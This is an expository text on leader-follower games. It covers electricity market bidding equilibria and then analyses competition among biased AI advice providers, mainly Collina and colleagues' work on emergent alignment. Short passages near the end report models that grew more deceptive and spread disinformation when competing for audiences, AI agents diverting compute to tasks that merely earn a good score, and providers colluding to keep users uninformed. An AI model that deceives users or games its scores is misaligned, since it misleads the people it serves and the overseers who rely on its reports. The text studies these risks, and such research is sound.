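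*The Competitive Effects of Transmission Capacity in A Deregulated Electricity Industry* (Borenstein, Bushnell and Stoft, 2000) shows that the flow on a line may be unrelated to how much competition the line creates, and that a firm may restrict its output to fill the line into the area it dominates. The 1997 working paper of the same title applied this analysis to the market California was about to open. It found that at least one firm could have an incentive to cause congestion, and that fairly small investments in transmission could increase competition by a surprising amount.

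The line limit creates kinks in the operator's response, but no jumps, because the bids curve upward. If each producer bid a constant price per unit instead, producer 1's output would jump from 5 + K to 5 − K as its bid rose above its rival's.

### Hu and Ralph's results for larger networks

Hu and Ralph (2007), in *Using EPECs to model bilevel games in restructured electricity markets*, study the same game with any number of generators and consumers on a network. Generators bid curves of the form aq + bq², and consumers may do so too. If every b is positive, the operator has a unique response that is piecewise linear in the a's, so a mixed-strategy equilibrium always exists. It is harder to determine when a pure-strategy equilibrium exists.

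Their main condition, for games where participants bid only a, is that when a generator raises its bid past a kink, its sales must fall at least as fast as before. Consumers must meet a matching condition. In the two towns, sales fall by half a unit per unit of bid before the line fills and not at all afterwards, so the condition fails.

Hu and Ralph prove that the condition holds if no transmission line ever reaches capacity and every participant always trades. It also holds if no line can reach capacity and the consumers are identical and don't bid, even if some generators sell nothing. In this second case, a generator that raises its bid can bring rivals back into the market, so its sales fall faster after the kink where they re-enter.

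Hu and Ralph also state that a pure equilibrium always exists when a network has two nodes and one line, provided that the consumers are identical and don't bid. They mention New Zealand, where a single link joins the two islands. The example of the two towns contradicts this result, even though Hu and Ralph's model requires demand to respond at least slightly to price. With K = 2, at least one producer can gain 3.6 or more by changing its bid, whatever the pair of bids, and a slight enough response in demand can't eliminate gains of that size. In their proof, Hu and Ralph reuse the argument for networks whose lines never fill and leave the rest as an exercise.

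Two of their examples show how sensitive the equilibrium is to a line limit. In the first, one generator sells to one consumer that also bids. Without a limit, they trade 1.125 units in the only equilibrium. With a limit of 1, there are infinitely many equilibria, and the price can be anything from 5 to 6.

The second example has two generators and a consumer at the corners of a triangle. Without line limits, the equilibrium sends about 0.94 units along the line between the generators. Limiting that line to 0.9, only 4% lower, leaves the game with no pure equilibrium. Before the line fills, one generator loses 3.75 units of sales for each unit it adds to its bid. Once the line is full, it loses only 1.25, so it has a reason to fill the line.

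Hu and Ralph also ran numerical tests on 30 random games, each with three generators on a triangular network. They compared solving all the generators' first-order conditions at once, as Leyffer and Munson do, with letting the generators take turns to update their bids. They then checked whether the points where turn-taking settled met those conditions:

| What generators bid | Solved all at once | Turn-taking settled | Turn-taking passed the check |
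|---|---|---|---|
| a only | 27 | 30 | 28 |
| b only | 26 | 30 | 30 |
| a and b | 27 | 27 | 0 |

Hu and Ralph suspect that the last row has to do with games that have many equilibria close together. The original two-producer case becomes such a game if producers also choose the slope s of their marginal bid, making the bid aq + sq²/2. For any permitted s, both producers bidding a = 5 with slope s is an equilibrium, and the price is 5 + 5s. A producer cares only about its final price and output, and many bids lead to the same pair. But the slope it picks affects how much its rival can gain by bidding higher.

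Letting producers bid only the slope, as in an exercise in *Introduction to Bilevel Optimization* (2025), doesn't solve the problem in this market. If a is fixed at zero and the operator pays both producers the same price, each producer's best slope is 1 more than its rival's, so both bid the steepest slope allowed.

Every solution that Hu and Ralph found by solving the conditions simultaneously was a *local* equilibrium, where no generator could gain by changing its bid slightly. They argue that this may be good enough, since cautious generators may only make small adjustments to their bids. But in the two-town example with K = 2, bids of 5 and 5 are also a local equilibrium, and either producer could gain 27 by raising its bid to 20. These bids would last only if neither producer ever tried a bid above 11.

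### Paying each producer its own bid

In *pay-as-bid* markets, each producer receives the amount stated in its own bid. In the two-producer case without a line, if producers can still choose only *a*, both choose 10. Buyers then pay an average of 12.5 per unit, compared with 10 when both producers receive the same price.

The result changes if producers can also choose how steeply their bids rise. Aussel, Bendotti and Pištěk (2016), in *Nash Equilibrium in a Pay-as-bid Electricity Market*, give necessary and sufficient conditions for an equilibrium in this kind of game, and explicit formulas for the equilibria. In the second part, they prove that only a linear bid, meaning a flat price per unit, can maximise a producer's profit. Flat bids can leave the operator indifferent between producers, so in a 2013 talk, *Electricity market*, they assume that it buys equal amounts from producers with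 identical bids.

Suppose both producers bid a flat price of 7. Each sells 5 units and earns 22.5. Producer 1 would earn 24.5 if it sold 7 units at that price, since its marginal cost only reaches 7 at the seventh unit. It can get as close to 24.5 as it likes with a marginal bid that starts just below 7 and rises to 7 at the seventh unit, but it can never reach 24.5, so it has no best response.

This temptation disappears only at a flat price of 5, where each producer sells exactly the 5 units it wants to sell. Both bidding 5 is therefore the only pure equilibrium, and buyers pay no more than they would if producers bid honestly and all received the same price.

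This equilibrium disappears if producer 2's marginal cost is 4 higher. Producer 1 then wants to sell exactly 5 units at a price of 5, while producer 2 wants to do so at 9, so no flat price suits both and the game has no pure equilibrium. Anderson, Holmberg and Philpott (2011), in *Mixed strategies in discriminatory divisible-good auctions*, study pay-as-bid markets where producers know one another's costs but not the demand. Pure equilibria typically don't exist there either, and when producers randomise their bids, production can be considerably more expensive than necessary.

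### How realistic the models are

The order of moves is realistic, since producers submit sealed bids and the operator acts on exactly those bids. The smooth bid curves are less realistic, because bids in real markets are step functions, such as 5 units at a price of 3 and another 5 at a price of 6. Aussel, Červinka and Marechal approximate these steps with quadratic curves in *Deregulated Electricity Markets with Thermal Losses and Production Bounds*.

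Steps can bring back ties and jumps, and they can leave the price undetermined. If demand is exactly 5 in the step example, any price from 3 to 6 would clear the market. A producer's profit then depends on which of these prices it expects, even if the operator has only one best choice of outputs. Aussel, Červinka and Marechal suggest assuming either the best or the worst price for the producer, or using a rule to select one. They compare this rule to software that set prices in some European markets.

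Hu and Ralph's model also leaves out firms that own plants in several places. Such a firm has more reason to bid high at one plant, because its other plants may make some of the sales that plant loses. The model assumes that no power is lost in transmission, but Brotcorne, Guillot and colleagues (2026) report in *Strategic Pricing in Electricity Markets with Pollution Constraints* that losses in Chile's grid can reach 30% of the energy transmitted.

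Brotcorne and colleagues show that transmission losses can make the follower easier to analyse. In their model, producers bid flat prices, and the operator also takes account of emissions. Losses grow with the square of the flow on a line. If two different sets of flows were both optimal, their average would lose less power, and the operator could use the power saved to cut its cost further, so only one set of flows can be optimal. With some further conditions and a tie-breaking rule, outputs and prices are unique too, so a modeller doesn't need to decide whether producers are optimistic or pessimistic. As in the stockpile game, though, a unique response doesn't guarantee a pure equilibrium.

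*Equilibria in Network-Constrained Markets with a System Operator* (Como, Fagnani and colleagues, 2025) changes the timing so that the operator moves at the same time as the producers, who choose quantities. This guarantees a pure equilibrium under standard concavity assumptions. Each producer treats the flows between markets as fixed, so it can't plan to fill a line by producing less. The model therefore removes the incentive that destroyed the equilibrium in the two-town example, although producers in a real market may still have it.

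Cambini, Castellani and Latini (2026), in *Projected solution of a pay-as-bid electricity market model*, extend the pay-as-bid model to irregular bid functions, which they approximate with quadratic ones. They prove that this approximate kind of solution exists for two producers, and for more under extra assumptions. *Iterative Methods for the Projected Solutions of Quasi-equilibrium Problems* (2025) develops numerical methods for finding such solutions. *Impact of Ramping Constraints on Electricity Market Outcomes* (2026) adds limits on how quickly plants can change their output, so a bid for one hour can affect production in the next. It leaves out the network to isolate this effect.

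In *A tractable multi-leader multi-follower peak-load-pricing model with strategic interaction*, Grimm, Nowak and colleagues (2021) note that studies of electricity markets often find only local equilibria or stationary points. They cite the full characterisation of pay-as-bid equilibria as an exception.

There is less evidence from real markets. Hu and Ralph use random games, and Brotcorne and colleagues use numerical examples. Como and colleagues use data from Italy's day-ahead market, but to validate a model in which the operator isn't a follower. They also cite research in which quantity-setting models explained market outcomes about as well as models with full bid curves, so it is hard to tell from outcomes alone which game the producers are playing.

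Researchers also can't tell from bids alone whether a producer is exploiting the operator's response, because producers' true costs are private. In the two-producer case, a marginal bid of 5 + q could come from a producer with a marginal cost of q that is exploiting the response, or from one bidding its true marginal cost of 5 + q. Distinguishing the two requires separate evidence on costs, such as fuel prices and the efficiency of each plant.

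## Applying the method: AI providers competing for one user

A company that trains an AI model may want its users to buy certain products or hold certain opinions. In *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (2026, first released in September 2025), Collina, Goel and colleagues ask whether a user can still get good advice when every available model is biased, but in different ways. They model the providers as leaders and the user as the follower. With the power producers, the main question was whether an equilibrium exists. Here one usually does, so the main question is how well the user does in it.

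### The players and the condition on the market

The user, whom the paper calls Alice, chooses an action a, such as a treatment for a patient. Its value depends on a state of the world y that nobody observes directly. She has some information about y, and the providers' models all have the same additional information. Her utility is u(a, y) and provider i's is Uᵢ(a, y), both between 0 and 1. A provider's utility therefore depends on her action and the state, but not on whether she uses its model.

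1. Each provider commits to a *conversation rule*, which gives the probabilities of its model's next message for any information it has and any conversation so far.
2. The user sees all the rules and decides how to question the models and how to act on their answers.
3. The user and the models receive their information. She talks to each model privately for a fixed number of rounds and then acts.

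A conversation rule represents a trained model together with its safety filters and refusal policy. The user learns from experience how the model answers, without inspecting it.

The main condition is *approximate market alignment*. It requires weights wᵢ that are zero or positive and sum to 1, and a constant c, such that

|w₁U₁(a, y) + … + wₖUₖ(a, y) + c − u(a, y)| ≤ ε

for every action and every state. No single provider has to share the user's goals, but some weighted average of the providers' utilities has to come within ε of hers, up to a constant. The set of all such averages is the *convex hull* of the providers' utilities.

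The condition can hold because the providers' biases cancel out, or because every provider aims at the user's utility with random errors, so that the average of many providers is close to it. In the second case, with 10 actions and 10 states, the paper's formula calls for 415 independent providers to make ε at most 0.1 with 95% confidence. Real markets have far fewer, and models trained on similar data are unlikely to err independently.

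### Two drug makers and a doctor

Collina and colleagues give the example of medical models, each made or sponsored by a drug company. Each model's objective rewards better treatments, other things being equal, but also rewards the use of that company's drugs. Each drug has only one maker, so these biases cancel when the models' objectives are averaged.

To put numbers on this, suppose drug A is better for 40% of patients and drug B for the other 60%, and only the models can tell which patient needs which. The doctor gets 1 for prescribing the better drug and 0 for the other. Provider A gets the doctor's payoff plus 1 if she prescribes A, and minus 1 if she prescribes B. Provider B's bonus is the reverse. The average of their payoffs is exactly the doctor's, so ε is zero. (Rescaling the payoffs to lie between 0 and 1 would change nothing.)

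If both models reveal nothing, the doctor prescribes B to everyone. If either one tells the truth, every patient gets the better drug:

| | Both models silent | At least one tells the truth |
|---|---|---|
| **Doctor** | 0.6 | 1 |
| **Provider A** | −0.4 | 0.8 |
| **Provider B** | 1.6 | 1.2 |

Provider A gains 1.2 by switching from silence to the truth, so silence isn't an equilibrium. Provider B loses 0.4 but can't prevent the switch. The same argument applies to any outcome where the doctor gets less than 1. The truth would then raise the providers' average payoff, so at least one of them would gain by telling it. The doctor therefore prescribes the better drug in every equilibrium, although each provider would rather sell its own drug to every patient.

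### The guarantee for a fully rational user

Let V be the utility the user would get from a single provider that shared her goals exactly. Collina and colleagues prove that she gets at least V − 2ε in every equilibrium if such a provider could lead her to the best action given everything she and the models know. This condition holds, for example, if messages are long enough to pass on all the models' information.

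The proof starts from any equilibrium and has a provider switch to the rule a perfectly aligned provider would use. The user could ignore all the other models, so she gets at least V after the switch. No provider gains by switching, because the starting point is an equilibrium. Multiplying each provider's inequality by its weight and adding the results shows that the weighted average of the providers' utilities is no higher after the switch than before. This average tracks the user's utility to within ε before and after the switch, so her utility after the switch is at most 2ε above her equilibrium utility.

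Adding the inequalities works only if the switch leads to the same outcome whichever provider makes it. A user who learns her best action takes it no matter who told her, as long as she breaks ties by a fixed rule. But if messages are too short to convey everything, she combines the switching provider's message with what she learns from the other models, and the outcome depends on which provider switched. Each provider might then lose by switching, so the argument fails.

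The providers also have to take account of one another. In the paper's example, a judge gets 2 for a correct verdict and 1 for a wrong one, and the defendant is guilty with probability ⅔. A prosecutor and a defence attorney advise her, and their payoffs add up to hers. If the prosecutor believes that nobody else is advising the judge, he reveals nothing, since she would convict anyway. The attorney, under the same belief, reports every innocent defendant and half of the guilty ones as innocent. A report of innocence is then right half the time, which leaves the judge indifferent, and she acquits when she is indifferent. She gets 5/3, the same as she would get by always convicting, whereas the truth would give her 2. A prosecutor who knew about the attorney would reveal who is guilty and double his payoff from ⅔ to 4/3.

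### Earlier work on several senders

Economists call this kind of advice *Bayesian persuasion*, after a 2011 paper by Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow in which one informed sender commits to a policy for what to tell a receiver. With only one sender, the receiver may gain almost nothing from the advice. *Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees* (Yachbes and Tardos, 2026) studies a user who guesses a string of bits with help from an AI whose objective is for her to guess 1 as often as possible. If the AI follows the policy that best serves this objective, she can expect at most 50% more correct guesses than she could make unaided, and no improvement if the bits are independent.

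Adding more senders doesn't always fix this. *Competition in Persuasion* (Gentzkow and Kamenica, 2011) shows that competition can increase or decrease how much the receiver learns, depending on which signals each sender can use. *Competing Persuaders in Zero-Sum Games* (Ravindran and Cui, 2020) characterises when senders with directly opposed interests reveal the state in every equilibrium. Collina and colleagues point out that this result requires the receiver to have a different best action in every state. Their own condition is weaker because it requires only that the biases cancel and that the user learn her best action.

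In *Competitive information disclosure by multiple senders* (2020), senders disclose the quality of their own proposals to win over a receiver. Each sender discloses more as the number of senders grows, but discloses everything only in the limit of infinitely many senders.

### A user who learns only approximately

If the user plays an exact best response, two conversations that leave her with nearly the same beliefs can lead her to different actions, which is a problem when her knowledge is slightly imprecise. The paper therefore also considers a user who commits to reporting her current estimate of each action's value in every round and to choosing at the end by the logit formula (*quantal response*), which smooths her choice as it did for the buyer facing two sellers.

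Small differences in belief now change her choices only a little, so it hardly matters which provider deviates. If the choice of deviator changes her utility by at most δ, she loses at most 2ε + δ compared with the reference rule. The proof equates her utility after a deviation with what she would get from the deviator alone. This isn't quite right, because extra information can slightly hurt someone who chooses by the logit formula. But if her estimates are accurate with or without that information, subtracting another δ from her utility covers the difference.

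The parameter λ measures how closely the user's choices follow her estimates. With n actions, she loses up to (ln n)/λ by sometimes choosing a worse action, so she wants a high λ. But if her estimates can be off by η, the bound on δ is e^(4λη) − 1, which grows exponentially with λ.

To bound η, the paper assumes that the user's and the models' information are *substitutes*, meaning roughly that each is less useful once she has the other. Honest conversation then leads to accurate, shared estimates. But the constants are so large that, even with two actions and perfect market alignment, guaranteeing a loss of at most 0.3 takes more than 10²² rounds of conversation. The theorem shows that the argument still holds with some imprecision, but its bound isn't useful for a real conversation.

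### A user who picks one provider

In the last version of the game, the user tries all the models and then uses only the one that gives her the highest expected utility. She gets at least V − 2ε in every equilibrium, with no assumption about what messages can convey.

If she got less, any provider could offer the perfectly aligned rule, and she would switch to it. She talks to only one model, so the outcome would be the same whoever made the offer, and the averaging argument again shows that at least one provider would gain. Providers she doesn't choose still care about her action, which is why they compete to be chosen. The benchmark V is weaker here, though, because the theorem guarantees her no more than a perfectly aligned model could provide, even if that model couldn't tell her everything she needs.

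### Rules instead of numbers

The providers choose whole rules, rather than outputs or bids as in the earlier games. With finitely many messages and pieces of information, a rule is a table of probabilities. The set of such tables is compact and convex, but continuity fails.

Suppose provider A is the doctor's only adviser, and its model recommends drug A to every patient who needs it and to two-thirds of the others. A recommendation of A is then right exactly half the time. If the doctor follows it when indifferent, she prescribes A to 80% of patients. If the model recommended A slightly more often, she would ignore it and prescribe B to everyone, so provider A's sales would fall from 80% of patients to zero. The follower's response therefore has no Lipschitz constant, and the existence theorem for convex games doesn't apply.

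An equilibrium exists for a different reason. If two models both reveal everything, neither provider can hide anything by changing its own model. This holds whatever the providers want, so we learn little about competition from the fact that a good equilibrium exists. The theorems matter because they also cover all the other equilibria.

*Multi-Sender Persuasion* (Hossain, Wang and colleagues, 2024) extends the full-disclosure equilibrium to senders who each have too few messages to reveal the state alone. It also uses neural networks to search for local equilibria in games without a market-alignment condition, and finds some that the senders prefer to full disclosure.

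Hossain and colleagues prove that finding a sender's best response is NP-hard even with two senders, and finding an equilibrium is PPAD-hard in general. Collina and colleagues accept that this makes equilibrium play a strong assumption, but their proofs use only the deviation to the perfectly aligned rule. The user is therefore protected as long as each provider considers that deviation, even if none of them can compute a best response.

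### What the experiments measured

Two experiments tested whether a combination of biased models can come close to a user's utility. In the first, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini rated 1,000 moral scenarios from the ETHICS dataset when prompted to judge like an ordinary person. These ratings stood in for the user's utility, and ratings from 100 rephrasings of the prompt stood in for the providers' utilities. In the second, the user's utility was the average human rating of each film in the MovieLens dataset, and the providers' utilities were the ratings from 100 versions of a prompt to rate films like a typical viewer.

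With all 100 providers, the best combination with nonnegative weights had a mean squared error about 52% lower than that of the best single provider on ETHICS, and about 75% lower on MovieLens. It used only about 18 providers on ETHICS and about 26 on MovieLens. On MovieLens, the simple average did worse than the best single provider, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that models' errors are random.

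The third dataset, OpinionQA, contains answers to US opinion surveys from real people and nine language models. For 50 randomly chosen people in each of four surveys, a weighted combination of models matched a person's answers better than the best single model did.

These results are encouraging but indirect. They are based on average errors, while the theorems use the largest error over all actions and states. More importantly, a model's film ratings or survey answers may not reflect what its provider wants users to do, which is what Uᵢ represents.

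A separate simulation computed equilibria for small games in which the user picks one of up to six providers. Her utility never fell below the theoretical bound and sometimes equaled it. Adding a second provider usually helped her a lot. The conference version of *Emergent Alignment via Competition* adds that competition doesn't always help when the market-alignment condition fails.

One of the simulated games shows how competition can work even then. In each of three states, the user has a best choice worth 0.92 to her and a compromise worth 0.78. Every provider gets 0.70 from the compromise. Providers 1, 2 and 3 each get 0.95 from her best choice in one state and 0.10 from her best choices in the other two. Providers 4 and 5 get only 0.10 from any of them. If the states are equally likely, the average payoffs are:

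| User's best choice in | User | Provider 1 | Provider 2 | Provider 3 | Providers 4 and 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No state | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| State 1 | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| States 1 and 2 | 0.87 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| All three | 0.92 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.10 |

Provider 1 alone would tell the user only when state 1 occurs. Provider 2 can then win the user by revealing state 2 as well, and provider 3 by revealing all three. Each move benefits the provider that makes it, but all five end up worse off than if everyone had recommended the compromise, as happens with the two leading firms in the output market. The user gets a good outcome even though no weighted average of the providers' utilities favours the user's best choice in more than one state. Market alignment is therefore sufficient for a good outcome but not necessary.

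### What can break the guarantee

**Collusion.** The five providers would all gain by agreeing to recommend the compromise, and a Nash equilibrium only rules out gains from one provider deviating alone. If market alignment holds exactly, the providers with positive weights can't all gain by keeping the user ignorant, because the weighted average of their payoffs is highest when she does best. But payments between providers can still make collusion worthwhile. Suppose provider B's payoffs in the drug example are five times as large. The biases still cancel if B gets a smaller weight, but B now loses 2 when A tells the truth, while A gains only 1.2. B could pay A 1.5 to stay silent, and both would be better off.

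Providers may not need an agreement to collude. In *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (2026), platforms and sellers come to exploit consumers jointly without communicating, and better-aligned shopping agents reduce the harm only modestly.

**Shared biases.** Suppose 60% of patients need a drug and the rest need none, and both providers are drug makers that get a bonus whenever the doctor prescribes one. If the bonus is below 1, the value of a correct decision, each provider gains by correcting the doctor's mistakes. If it is above 1, both models can give her no information in equilibrium, so she prescribes to everyone and is right 60% of the time. Adding a third drug maker wouldn't help, but adding a health insurer with an equal and opposite bias would, because the average of its utility and a drug maker's is the doctor's utility.

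**Commitment.** For commitment to work, the user has to know the rules, and Bagwell's example showed that even slight misreadings can undo it. *Truthful AI Advisors* (2026) argues that language models usually give advice after seeing the relevant input and can't bind themselves to a policy that outsiders can verify, so it uses a model of *cheap talk*, in which advisers make no commitments. In its benchmark, the state is a number from 0 to 1, and the adviser wants the user's action to be slightly too high. With a bias of 0.01, the adviser can credibly say only which of seven intervals contains the state. With a bias of 0.12, it can credibly say only whether the state is below or above 0.26.

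Collina and colleagues argue that commitment is a fair description of current systems because training a model is expensive and its weights stay fixed after release. They acknowledge that cheap talk may fit better as AI agents remember more and change over time.

**Users who make mistakes.** The user in these theorems draws correct conclusions from everything she hears, which real people don't always do. In the laboratory study *Competition in Persuasion: An Experiment* (2021), adding a second sender gave receivers more information and higher payoffs, but didn't lead to full disclosure. Providers that profit from being chosen may also learn to deceive their audience. *Moloch's Bargain* reports that when language models competed for simulated audiences, a 6.3% increase in sales came with 14% more deceptive marketing, and a 4.9% gain in vote share came with 22.3% more disinformation. This happened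 even when the models had instructions to stay truthful.

*AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026) studies a different market force. In its model, firms' AI agents can divert computing power from useful work to tasks that merely earn them a good score. Diversion lowers wages, which makes the remaining useful work more profitable and discourages further diversion. But diversion also raises the risk of a loss that hits all firms, which weakens this deterrent and can leave the economy stuck with a lot of diversion.

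### Many users and unequal information

*Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) extends the model to many users with different goals. If providers can treat users differently, a version of market alignment for each user protects all of them in every equilibrium. That condition isn't enough if each provider must offer everyone the same model.

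For example, suppose two users each get 1 for correctly identifying one of 20 equally likely states and 0.1 for not guessing. Provider 1 gets ⅓ if user 1 is right and ⅔ if user 2 doesn't guess. Provider 2's payoffs are the same with the users swapped. If each provider offers one public model, that model informs both users or neither. Each provider prefers to inform neither, so there is an equilibrium in which neither model reveals the state. With personalised models, provider 1 would inform only user 1, raising its payoff from ⅔ to 1, and provider 2 would likewise inform only user 2. Both users then learn the state, and each provider gets ⅓.

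Public models do protect users if each provider's utility is close to a weighted sum of the users' own utilities and the models can reveal everything they know. This condition is harder to meet. In the paper's test on OpinionQA, with demographic groups as users and language models as providers, the fitting error was 30–40% larger than under the personalised condition. The guarantee also multiplies that error by a factor that depends on how little weight the providers put on the worst-served group. With one provider, this factor ranged from about 7 to over 10,000, but adding one or two more reduced it sharply. Some groups were harder to fit than others even under the personalised condition, and the very conservative were consistently the hardest political group to fit.

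The extension also allows providers to have different information, but it guarantees only what a perfectly aligned model could achieve with the information they all share. If only provider A's model could tell which drug a patient needs, provider B couldn't reveal it, and the doctor could be back at 0.6. *Multi-Sender Bayesian Persuasion with Imperfect Information* (2026) offers a partial remedy for cases where each sender sees a different part of the state. The receiver can choose her actions by a randomised policy that makes truthful reporting an equilibrium and still gives her the highest possible payoff.
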